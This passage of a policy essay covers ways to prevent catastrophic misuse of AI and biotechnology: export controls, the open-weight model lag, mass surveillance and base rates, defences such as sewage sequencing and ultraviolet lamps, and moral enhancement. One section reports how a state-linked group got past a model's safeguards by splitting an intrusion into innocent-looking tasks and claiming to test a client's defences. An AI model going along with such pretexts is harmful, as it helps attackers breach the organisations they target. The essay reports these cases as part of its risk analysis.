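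By Becker's reasoning, a $3 million penalty would barely deter a company of that size, so bad publicity probably has more effect. Neither the European law nor New York's contains the outright ban on releasing dangerous weights that Hendrycks and colleagues want.

At the federal level, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. Companies that break it face no legal penalty. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and focused on measures such as internal and external safety audits.

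The American government had already shown in June that it could act much more forcefully. According to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, an executive order of 2 June set up voluntary security assessments and ruled out compulsory licences before a model's release. Ten days later, Anthropic received an export-control directive, which a US official confirmed came from the Commerce Department. It required the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers. Associated Press' *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the directive the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government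 orders limiting foreign access*, earlier American controls had concentrated on chips and tools.

The directive showed that a government can get a model withdrawn from hundreds of millions of people within hours, as long as one company runs it. It is much less clear whether this made anyone safer. The letter gave no details, but Anthropic believed officials were worried about a way around Fable's cyber safeguards. It replied that the method had revealed only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but if it was right, an attacker could have switched to another supplier.

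Since October, federal action has mostly concerned chips. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. A week later it blacklisted seven companies in Southeast Asia, including Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer suspected of helping to supply China. Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where their chips are, which is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. But these measures mainly target a rival state rather than terrorists.

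Congress may go further in 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. A draft of the FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. The law firm Crowell & Moring finds support in both parties for mandatory safety frameworks but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain while Trump is president (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

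### How long the control window stays open

Developers can control a capability only until someone publishes an open-weight model with the same capability, because anyone can download that model's weights. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the gap on cyber tasks was four to seven months.

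Price is another obstacle, and it is falling quickly. MIT's FutureTech group found in November 2025 that the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Take a task that costs $10,000 to run today:

| Time from now | Cost of the same task |
|---|---|
| 4 months | $4,600–5,800 |
| 7 months | $2,600–3,900 |
| 1 year | $1,000–2,000 |
| 2 years | $100–400 |

When an open-weight model catches up, the task still costs a few thousand dollars. That would discourage people who are just curious, but hardly anyone who has spent months planning an attack. After two years, almost anyone could afford the task.

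These figures describe averages on tests, and a dangerous skill might spread faster or more slowly. The price trend also partly reflects competition between companies, which doesn't help someone running a model in private. The lag could change, because it depends on a small number of developers who choose to publish their weights. Governments could press them to wait, although some are Chinese and outside the reach of American law.

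A published model may still require more computing power than most people own. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, estimates that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Until then, many users would have to rent computers, and cloud companies could check who they were. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) expects Congress to look more closely at the hosting of Chinese open-weight models, which would put some pressure on these companies.

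A new AI capability can probably be controlled for about four to seven months, while only its developer and close rivals have it. Cloud companies could partly control it for perhaps another year or two. The first period can start before public release if the developer initially keeps the model to itself, as Anthropic largely did with Mythos.

### Spending the time on adaptation

Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, thinks Hendrycks and colleagues have chosen the wrong goal. They point to a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used to train models and the models' test results, and they infer that restricting chips will restrict terrorists. Toner replies that the inference holds only for frontier models, the best at any given time, which cost more to build each year. She argues that misuse depends on a fixed level of capability, such as being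 able to help a novice make a dangerous germ, and that this level gets cheaper to reach each year.

She asks us to imagine that nuclear weapons had needed less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could have watched the big enrichment plants. Eventually the traces of uranium in ordinary soil would have been enough for a bomb, and inspectors would have had to watch everyone with a large plot of land. Nonproliferation would have become both more intrusive and less effective. In her view, chip controls can limit who builds the largest clusters, but they are useless against someone with eight chips in a basement.

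Toner calls the gap between frontier models and the models everyone has an "adaptation buffer". During this period, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen society's defences. She supports modest delays, such as keeping the newest models private for months or years, and better forecasting, so that work on defences can start sooner. She suspects many supporters of nonproliferation really want only a delay of a year or two, or are more worried about losing control of AI itself.

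The short window also weakens Toner's proposal. In 2025 she judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known germs. At the lags measured since then, open models would have caught up in well under a year, and few governments can rebuild their defences against disease that fast. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short and the damage huge, but still thinks using the buffer well is a better bet than trying to stop the spread.

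Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, worry more about the harm the attempt would do. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that government action becomes more "extraordinary", and needs a stronger justification, the more it has of three features: it responds to harm that hasn't happened yet, it restricts people other than the wrongdoers, and it bypasses the normal democratic process. The June directive against Anthropic had all three to some degree. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

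Kapoor and Narayanan consider chip controls a modest measure that buys a few months at most. A government that wanted more would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They recall that American officials once imposed export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer for releasing some. The government eventually backed down, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. They also fear that a country relying on a single chokepoint would be badly exposed if a technical advance made models much cheaper to train.

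They challenge supporters of strong controls to say where the controls would stop. Hendrycks and colleagues reject licensing and would ban only the release of weights above a stated level of danger. But as costs fell, this ban would cover more people every year, starting with a few large companies and extending to small firms and eventually hobbyists. To enforce it against hobbyists, the authorities would have to watch what hobbyists did on their own computers.

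The encryption case shows how hard it is for a government to contain software, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Encryption mostly protects people, so losing control of it did little harm. If a government lost control of an AI model that helped people make pandemic germs, the harm could be enormous.

### What a short delay is worth

Delaying a capability's spread by a few months can still prevent a lot of expected harm. In Sotos's example with 30,000 capable actors, the total risk of catastrophe is about 3 per cent a year. If those people would get their capability from AI, keeping it from them for four months avoids a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and seven months avoids nearly 2 per cent. Few safety measures prevent so much, though these numbers depend on Sotos's assumptions.

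However, delay only postpones the danger unless somebody uses the time to prepare. Otherwise, the yearly risk after the delay is the same as it would have been without it. If vaccines or better filters will be ready on a certain date, each month of delay before then means one less month of exposure. Supporters of delay therefore need Toner's adaptation, and she accepts that adaptation requires some delay.

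Physical chokepoints can have a larger and longer-lasting effect, because an attacker can't get materials from an AI model. If universal DNA screening cut access a hundredfold, as Esvelt hopes, the 30,000 would fall to 300, and Sotos's median time to catastrophe would rise from 23 years to about 2,300. If screening cut access only tenfold, the median would still be 231 years. AI might help some buyers get past the checks, so governments would have to keep improving them.

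Kapoor and Narayanan also favour better screening of these orders and tracking who has access to dangerous materials. So they accept that the state should coerce some suppliers. They object to coercing mainly AI developers, because a limit on a general-purpose model affects everyone who uses it, whereas DNA screening mostly affects laboratories.

Cyber attacks have no equivalent of the DNA order. The attacker needs a computer, an internet connection and a capable model, and once he can download the model, no specialised supplier can refuse him. For cyber attacks, controlling suppliers may therefore gain only the months before open-weight models catch up, plus whatever protection cloud companies' checks provide. For biological attacks, it could gain years, as long as attackers have to buy their materials from suppliers who screen orders.

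## Surveillance and interception before the act

When suppliers can no longer keep an attacker from getting the means to cause a catastrophe, the state can still try to find out what he is doing and stop him, even if no threat would deter him.

Bostrom turns to interception because he thinks secrecy, controls on materials, deterrence and more careful risk assessment each fail against some possible technologies. If anyone could cause mass destruction with common materials, he thinks states would have to watch their citizens closely enough to catch whoever started preparing. Criminal law already lets police arrest some people before they act, because conspiracy to murder is a crime even if nobody dies. But police now catch only some plotters, and in Bostrom's scenarios they would have to catch nearly all.

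### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" is named after Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could see into every cell. In Bostrom's version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive, tracking the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may remove the tag only where other sensors cover them, as they would in most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Other people and programs monitor the officers.

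Such a system would capture whatever people typed and read, so the police wouldn't need to break encryption. That would include what people type into an AI model in private, where the model's developer can't see it.

Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP if it cost about $140 per person per year. For 8 billion people, that comes to $1.12 trillion out of roughly $120 trillion. He does not estimate what the tags would cost, so $140 is better read as a price the world could afford. He thinks savings from reducing ordinary crime would probably cover the expense.

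Bostrom says almost nothing about the downsides of preventive policing, because he considers them well known, and he does not judge whether the benefits outweigh them. He claims only that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives us reason to want stronger preventive policing, roughly in proportion to how probable the hypothesis is. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson objected that anyone looking for unnoticed benefits of more governance should also look for unnoticed costs.

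### What the watchers would need to see

According to Bostrom, whether interception is feasible depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether observers can distinguish them from behaviour the state doesn't want to ban. The police have far more chances to stop an attack that takes five people a year to prepare than one that takes an afternoon at a keyboard.

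Telling the guilty from the innocent may be the hardest part of stopping an attack in advance. A scientist developing a vaccine and one planning an attack may do similar work for weeks, and a security firm testing a client's network uses much the same tools as a criminal breaking into it. An officer who can see everything they do still has to guess why. Bostrom thinks a state that fully used existing technology could probably stop a considerable share of these dangers. That is believable for slow and unusual preparations, but much less so for quick ones that resemble ordinary work.

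### The base-rate problem

When dangerous people are very rare, even a very accurate detector flags mostly innocent people. Suppose one person in a million is dangerous, or 8,000 out of 8 billion, though the true share is very uncertain. Suppose also that a detector catches 99 per cent of dangerous people and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. These error rates are invented, and the arithmetic is not Bostrom's. The detector would catch 7,920 dangerous people, miss 80, and flag about 8 million innocent people.

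Only about one in 1,000 people flagged by this detector is dangerous. Bostrom mentions a policy of locking up anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has a greater than 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. He expects that after losing a few great cities, the public would accept jailing 100 innocent people for every real plotter. Even by that standard, a flag from this detector would not justify an arrest.

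So the police would check again. The table shows what happens if they act only against people who fail every check, assuming that each check is as accurate as the first and that its errors are independent of the others.

| Checks failed | Dangerous people caught | Dangerous people missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,920 | 80 | 8,000,000 |
| 2 | 7,841 | 159 | 8,000 |
| 3 | 7,762 | 238 | 8 |

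Follow-up checks clear nearly all the innocent people, but they never find the 80 whom the first detector missed, and each check also clears a few more dangerous people by mistake. To miss fewer, the police would have to flag anyone who sets off either of two different detectors. That would cut the misses from 80 to about one but double the false alarms to 16 million.

Real checks would do worse than this because their errors would not be independent. An attacker who has learned to look normal will probably pass the second check too, and an amateur chemist who triggers a false alarm in one program may well trigger one in the next.

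The number of officers needed to follow up on alarms depends on how much the police can already see. If the detector makes new mistakes each day, it raises 8 million false alarms a day. Officers who can open a live feed might clear each alarm in five minutes, which would take about 83,000 of them on eight-hour shifts. If detectives instead had to spend two days on each person, 16 million of them would have to be at work at any one time. A state with total surveillance can therefore resolve its false alarms with relatively few officers, while a state that watches people less closely will have suspicions it lacks the staff to check.

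In the "easy nukes" scenario, the 80 missed people could destroy 80 cities, which would be horrific but probably wouldn't devastate civilisation. If each could instead release a germ that kills billions, missing 80 would probably mean failure.

### How police have foiled plots

Most of the evidence on real interceptions comes from terrorism, and it suggests that tips and ordinary police work contribute more than mass surveillance. *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) examined 86 foiled and completed plots against American targets from 1999 to 2009. Law enforcement or the general public provided the first clue to more than 80 per cent of the foiled plots. Tips from the public and informants stopped about 40 per cent of the plots, and police stumbled on nearly one in five while investigating seemingly ordinary crimes. A later project analysed more than 600 plots for mass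 attacks, including some with personal motives. According to the Office of Justice Programs' *Protecting Against Mass Attacks*, reports from the public prevented almost two-thirds of the foiled plots that the project highlighted.

Dahl (2011) argues in *The Plots that Failed* that agencies usually stop plots by getting precise information about a particular group's plan, most often through ground-level work in their own country. They rarely do it by linking scattered data, as people commonly imagine. The American Security Project's *Ordinary Measures, Extraordinary Results* reports a similar pattern in 32 foiled attacks, most of which involved traditional police methods, alert citizens or help from foreign police.

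In 2014 a federal oversight board reviewed the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The board judged more favourably a programme aimed at selected foreigners, which had provided the first lead in about 30 cases. So electronic surveillance can uncover plots, at least when the agency already has some reason to watch the person.

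Carafano, Zuckerman and McNeill (2010), in *30 Terrorist Plots Foiled*, view government powers more favourably. They credit law enforcement with stopping 28 of the 30 plots they count. In the other two, passengers and crew overpowered men trying to blow up airliners. The three authors also warn that critics were threatening the tools investigators needed.

One of those men, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, nearly succeeded on Christmas Day 2009 even though his father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria about him. Officials put his name in a database of about 550,000 people, but not on the list that would have kept him off the plane. *When “Top Secret America” Could Not Connect the Dots* (Breslow, 2013) describes four American cases in which attackers evaded the authorities until very late. The volume of leads is part of the difficulty. American agencies have reportedly followed up more than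 5,000 a day, or about 1.8 million a year, while Strom and colleagues found about eight plots a year.

All these counts are rough. According to a Belfer Center policy brief, successes get less publicity than failures, and several of the main public databases leave out foiled attacks. But Dahl notes that organisations studying terrorism prosecutions think the government has exaggerated how many plots it foiled. Nobody can count the plotters who gave up before anyone noticed them.

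Strom and colleagues also found that people acting alone carried out their plots nearly twice as often as groups did, so a larger share of plots may be carried out if AI lets more attackers work without accomplices. They warn that racial, religious or ideological profiling damages the trust that produces tips. A government that still depends on tips might therefore catch fewer attackers if its surveillance angers the public.

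### What AI companies report

AI companies have published some results of monitoring their users. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of malicious users since February 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic reported banning a criminal who had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them.

That November, Anthropic described a spying campaign against about 30 targets, which it blamed on a Chinese state group. The company had noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days tracing and banning accounts and warning victims. By then the spies had already broken into a few of the targets. They had divided the work into innocent-looking tasks and told the model they were testing a client's defences, which made the attack hard to distinguish from lawful work.

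These are the companies' own accounts, and they cover only the users the companies caught. We can't work out a detection rate without knowing how many users they missed.

Somebody also has to act on a warning. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user in British Columbia over violent content. Its staff considered telling the police but decided they had not seen a credible and imminent plan. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, and OpenAI then discovered that they had opened a second account. The company said it would refer more such cases to the police. This should catch more attackers, but it will also send the police to more people who would never have hurt anyone.

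### Abuse by the watchers

A state with enough surveillance to stop every attack could also use it to stop every protest. Bostrom acknowledges that total surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people too cautious to say anything unpopular. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) lists AI-powered surveillance among the developments that make a lasting, worldwide and repressive autocracy more likely. If nobody could ever overthrow such a regime, it might do as much harm as the attacks its founders had hoped to prevent.

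The state can't easily avoid this danger by waiting to build the system until it is needed. Bostrom thinks construction would take many years, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off, though he admits this would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in people's homes that the authorities switch on only with a warrant. Even if officials obeyed the law for years, worse people might one day control the cameras, which would be hard to remove.

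Outsiders might also take control of a surveillance system. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders listened to the phones of the Greek prime minister and about 100 other people by secretly activating wiretapping software that Vodafone had in its network but had not yet put into use.

In terms of Sotos's model, the people in charge of the surveillance would be a new group capable of causing catastrophe. There would be few of them, but the motive to worry about would be the desire for power, which is far more common than the desire for mass death. The governments of Stalin and Mao killed millions of their own citizens without anything like this surveillance system, and no private individual has ever killed that many people.

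Bostrom's main safeguard is "structured transparency". Several independent bodies would have to agree before the surveillance system could operate, and each official would see only the information they needed. Like the rule that two officers must turn their keys to launch a missile, this safeguard is weak if one leader controls everyone who must agree. Bostrom leaves open how likely it is to work. He adds that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a crueller one built in a panic, and that even some extra risk of tyranny might be worth accepting. That depends on the probabilities of catastrophe and tyranny, which are both unknown.

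Nielsen is very reluctant to accept Bostrom's scheme, and cites the record of the Stasi and the KGB. But he thinks Apple, Google, Microsoft and the National Security Agency have done surprisingly little harm to individuals, considering how much they know. He asks whether engineers and lawyers could create "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic risks and leave people at least as free as they are now. He sees plenty of room for improvement because past systems mostly lacked outside oversight, competition and division of work between groups with different motives. He doesn't yet have a design. Apple's record is also only limited reassurance because, as he says, Apple has no power of life and death over him.

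### Countries that refuse

Surveillance at home doesn't detect an attacker in a country that doesn't watch its citizens. If one person in a million is dangerous, a country of 80 million contains 80 dangerous people, as many as the imaginary detector misses in the whole world. If that country opted out, the number of undetected dangerous people would roughly double, and more might move there.

If one person could start a pandemic that kills billions, Bostrom thinks even a single state without adequate controls would be unacceptable, including a well-run democracy with a constitutional right to privacy. He compares such a state to a failed one that shelters pirates and terrorists. Some global authority, or conceivably a dominant superpower, would have to make it comply. Preventive policing of individuals therefore depends on coercing states. A world government would also be a single point of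 failure if bad leaders captured it.

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask who would decide what humanity needs protection from. They consider Bostrom's hypothesis the most dramatic example of an uncritical faith in security, and they fear that a "global security elite" would provide this protection within existing international hierarchies. They distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which is only a condition that makes future harm possible. Measures against every risk have no obvious stopping point. Bostrom would presumably reply that he wants only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns. But a tag that records everything doesn't enforce that limit, so the public would have to rely on the officials who run it.

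### What surveillance would not fix

Bostrom argues that ubiquitous surveillance and effective global governance together would make it safe to continue technological development. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, describes a danger that these measures could miss because it needs no attacker. As systems become more efficient and more dependent on one another, a single failure can spread. In 2011, for example, the Japanese tsunami closed the one factory that supplied pigment to all the carmakers' metallic paint suppliers. In Manheim's simplest model, a system fails if any of its parts does, so a system with 100 parts that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing has a 63 per cent chance of failing. He would invest in resilience, which preventive policing does not provide. He regards his hypothesis as compatible with Bostrom's, so his argument limits what surveillance can achieve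 but doesn't show that it is useless against attackers. However, a worldwide surveillance network would itself be a large, complicated system that people might come to rely on just as heavily.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, worries that surveillance would create some of the people it is supposed to catch. He names the effect after a character in a Chinese novel who turns against humanity after the Cultural Revolution destroys her family. How much this matters depends on how effective the surveillance is. If it stopped 99 per cent of attackers, it would do more harm than good only if it multiplied their number by more than a hundred. If it stopped half, doubling their number would cancel the benefit.

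### Watching a few laboratories and materials

Most of these objections are much weaker if the state watches fewer people. Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures, such as tracking key biological materials and equipment, monitoring scientists in laboratories, running background checks on staff at some of those laboratories, and making it easier for colleagues to report concerns. DNA-synthesis screening takes the same approach.

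The base-rate problem also becomes manageable. Among the 30,000 people whom Esvelt thought able to assemble a known virus, the same detector would wrongly flag about 30. Investigators could examine each case carefully without putting cameras in anyone's home, and a future dictator would gain little from inheriting the investigators' records.

Narrow monitoring still depends on the monitors doing their job. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, worked in a secure army laboratory. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later concluded that his psychiatric history would have disqualified him from a security clearance if officials had known about it.

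Surveillance also works only while attackers must pass through places the state watches. Bostrom expects that some dangerous techniques would at first require special equipment and training, perhaps for several years, and warns that partial measures may protect us only for a time. For software attacks, the nearest equivalent to a monitored laboratory is an AI company's record of what its users do, but such records don't cover models that people run themselves.

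## Defences and changed motives as alternatives to coercion

An attack can fail even if nobody deterred the attacker, refused to supply him or noticed what he was doing. A germ he releases may not spread, or engineers may restart the power grid a few hours after he shuts it down. Fewer people might also want to attack. Good defences and better motives would both reduce the danger without anyone having to identify the dangerous person, which is difficult to do with threats and surveillance.

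### Avoid, defend, remedy

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues use "adaptation" for anything that reduces the harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it. The word has a similar meaning in climate policy, where a sea wall counts as adaptation because it limits the damage from warming without reducing emissions. Bernardi and colleagues expect adaptation to matter more as AI gets cheaper and developers become harder to control.

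Adaptive measures can be grouped by when they act, into avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose terrorists use AI to attack a country's power grid. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive, for example through treaties that help police prosecute attackers abroad. Defence aims to make the attempt fail, for example by using AI to find and repair the grid's software flaws first. Remedy limits the harm after the power goes out, for example through backup generators in hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

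Bernardi and colleagues count threats of punishment as a form of avoidance, so avoidance can still fail against people who ignore them. Defence and remedy don't depend on people responding to threats. A hospital generator works equally well whether a fanatic, a careless engineer or a storm caused the power cut, so its cost is easier to justify when nobody knows how likely an attack is.

The framework is for finding measures, and Bernardi and colleagues make no claim about how well their examples would work. They also warn that a society may understand a danger long before it acts. Governments took decades to do much about smoking after its effects were widely understood.

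### Stopping an epidemic without a vaccine

The most detailed plan for defence is Esvelt's plan for pandemics. His proposals for delaying the spread of biological weapons depend on suppliers and scientists, and he wants to use the delay to build defences that would work against almost any contagious germ.

Esvelt doesn't think vaccines alone would be enough. The American and G7 plans aim for a vaccine within 100 days of sequencing a new virus. But the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus had infected a quarter of Americans and perhaps half of Europeans within 100 days of being sequenced in South Africa. A virus released in several airports at once would spread even faster, and a skilled attacker could alter it to evade known vaccines. He concludes that a reliable defence has to prevent infection.

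Defence against a pandemic begins with early warning. Any germ that causes a pandemic has genetic material, which becomes exponentially more common as the germ spreads. Esvelt proposes sequencing all the genetic material in sewage from airports and arriving aircraft, and looking for fragments that keep multiplying. Laboratories wouldn't need to know what they were looking for, so an attacker couldn't escape detection by choosing an unfamiliar virus. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found 15 days sooner is one thirty-second of the size. He estimates that a basic worldwide network would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, and one covering all 328 American ports of entry less than a billion. Such a network would not detect a poison, or a germ that doesn't pass between people.

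The next step is to keep society running. Esvelt calculates that about 10 per cent of Americans do work that nobody can postpone in a deadly pandemic, such as supplying food, water and power, policing, and caring for the sick. He proposes stockpiling comfortable powered respirators, which blow filtered air into a mask, for these workers. Without them, the workers might reasonably stay at home, and a shortage of food or water could then kill uninfected people.

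Even an excellent respirator lets some virus through. In Esvelt's rough example, someone sharing a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to 10,000 infectious units of virus, and a good filter would let through between one and six of them. He therefore wants respirators that also kill the virus with ultraviolet light, and that workers can take off without touching a contaminated surface.

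His last measure, overhead ultraviolet lamps, needs no cooperation from the public. The lamps use wavelengths that kill germs in the air but, according to studies so far, barely penetrate human skin or eyes. Together with better ventilation, the lamps could slow an epidemic before anyone knew it had begun.

How much they must achieve depends on the germ. If each patient would otherwise infect R others, an outbreak shrinks once the defences prevent more than

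1 − 1/R

of those infections. For R = 3, that is 67 per cent. For measles, where R is around 15, it is 93 per cent. Suppose that ventilation prevents 60 per cent of infections and lamps prevent 60 per cent of the rest. Together they prevent 84 per cent, which would end the first outbreak but not the second. Imperfect defences can therefore defeat some attacks completely and merely slow others.

### Fewer capable actors

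Defences like these would reduce E, the number of capable actors in Sotos's model. Someone who can make a virus but can't get it to spread through buildings with clean air would no longer count, even though he still has his skill and still wants to kill.

Sotos suggests comparing the time needed to build a defence with the time until the cumulative risk reaches 1 per cent. With 10,000 capable actors, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of acting per year, the risk reaches 1 per cent in about ten years. A defence that leaves only 1,000 people able to succeed would extend this to about a hundred years. But if the defence takes 20 years to build, the cumulative risk will have reached about 2 per cent before it is ready.

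A defence that stops 90% of attacks might always stop the same 90% of attackers, or it might have a 90% chance of stopping any attacker on each attempt. In the second case, an attacker who escapes arrest can keep trying, and after seven independent attempts he is more likely than not to have succeeded. Defence therefore works better when police can find the people behind failed attacks.

Sotos warned that attackers can get around a defence aimed at one germ by switching to another. If biology allows a million different attacks and each takes a year to counter, some attack would remain possible for a million years. By this reasoning, cleaner air is a better investment because it works against nearly every airborne germ.

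### "Deterrence by resilience"

In the Harvard report *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) present a similar case to the American government. They argue that the usual forms of deterrence are increasingly inadequate against biological attacks, because investigators may not know who was responsible and the attacker may be a private group. They propose reducing the damage an attack can do and speeding up recovery, until adversaries lose confidence that an attack would achieve anything.

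Much of their plan is to pay for emergency capacity in advance. They want a nationwide monitoring system with a dedicated fund that releases money automatically in an emergency. They propose a reserve of laboratories, computing power and factories that the government could call on in a crisis, as it can already call on commercial airliners. Major hospitals would keep clinical trials ready to start. This would remove some of the delays that faster vaccine design can't.

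Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite at least 7 million reported deaths from COVID-19 and about $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024. Esvelt thinks a couple of billion dollars a year would pay for monitoring that reliably detects every exponentially spreading biological threat. A century of that monitoring would cost around 1.5 per cent of the output lost to COVID-19.

Calling the plan "deterrence" overstates what it can do against the people who matter most here. A government that expects no strategic benefit from a biological attack has a good reason not to launch one, but a person who wants mass death may be satisfied with far less than victory. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe something close to deterrence by denial, with recovery added. Its main value against a fanatic is that it saves lives after he attacks.

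The plan also involves some coercion, because it would require companies to screen DNA orders and test advanced AI models for biological dangers.

### What happens when both sides invest

AI can help defenders as well as attackers, so it isn't obvious which side gains as it improves. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) find that if both sides put more effort into looking for software flaws, attackers gain at first and defenders later.

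In their simplest model, a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, at random and independently. The defender repairs whatever he finds, so the expected number that only the attacker knows is

A · (1 − D/N)

Take a system with 100 flaws, and let both sides find equally many:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
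| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more flaws to use. Later the defender has found nearly all of them, so the attacker has few left. If both sides use similar AI tools and tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better than the table shows.

More investment by both sides will eventually favour defenders only if they can cover every route of attack and a fully covered route is safe. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship could ever fire enough interceptors to stop every missile. If 80 per cent of interceptors hit, two missiles get through when ten interceptors are fired at ten missiles, and 200 get through when 1,000 are fired at 1,000. In that case, more investment by both sides helps the attacker.

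Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work, but their conditions are useful for thinking about them. Defenders who make a separate vaccine for each germ will probably never cover every route of attack, because the number of possible germs is enormous. Filters and lamps clean the air that an airborne germ has to travel through, and the amount of indoor air is limited. So attackers may have the advantage when defenders rely on vaccines, but may lose it when defenders clean the air. Nobody has yet built air-cleaning defences on the necessary scale.

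For now, attackers seem to have the advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study that found offence ahead of defence in biosecurity, and AI may widen the gap. Having a better model than the attacker may not be enough. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein predictor that might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with help from a somewhat weaker model. Attackers may also learn from AI tools built for defence.

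### Where defence lags

A software company can send a repair to millions of computers within days, and developers and their chosen partners usually have the newest AI models before attackers can get open-weight versions. Defenders can use that interval, which Toner calls the "adaptation buffer", to find flaws before attackers do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work on the cyber threats that followed Anthropic's Mythos model as crucial preparation for the next generation of attacks.

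A software fix protects only the systems on which someone installs it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017 for the flaw that the WannaCry worm exploited two months later, yet the worm disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly points out that defenders benefit from rising investment in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model only if they invest themselves. A hospital or a small water company may have old equipment and nobody to maintain it, and an attacker can choose the worst-defended target.

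Buildings take much longer to protect than software. When Esvelt wrote in 2022, nobody had tested how well his preferred lamps reduced infection in human populations. One international body had an exposure limit about 20 times stricter than the main American one, and would not raise it without several new safety studies. The cheap version needed light-emitting diodes at least 50 times more efficient than those available.

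The lamps that existed cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year for every 100 square metres, or $1,000 to $2,000 per worker in an office with ten square metres for each. Esvelt puts the yearly cost of common infections at about $2,000 per American worker, so the lamps would have had to prevent at least half of those infections to pay for themselves. Employers might install cheaper lamps without being told to, which would solve much of the political problem. Until lamps are cheaper, governments have to pay for something that will seem useless in most years.

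Bostrom bases a general policy, "differential technological development", on this difference in speed. Even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, governments and scientists can still influence the order. He argues that they should speed up protective technologies, such as disease monitoring, and slow down those that mainly make destruction easier. He admits that this can't solve the problem if destruction keeps its advantage however far technology advances. For example, no known defence can protect a city from a nuclear bomb that has already reached its centre.

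### The case for moral enhancement

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu would try to change what people want. They argue for this in a 2008 article and a book, *Unfit for the Future* (2012).

They first claim that harming people is easier than benefiting them to the same degree. Most drivers could kill several pedestrians on an ordinary day, but few will ever have the chance to save several lives at once. A body stays alive only if many things work together, so a killer needs to disrupt only one of them. A rescuer can save someone only if that person is already in danger and the rescuer can remove the danger.

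Technology increases people's power both to help and to harm. Smallpox eradication saved tens of millions of lives, but it took thousands of health workers and the cooperation of nearly every government. Someone spreading a disease doesn't need such cooperation. Persson and Savulescu expect that as science advances, small groups and eventually individuals will become able to kill millions.

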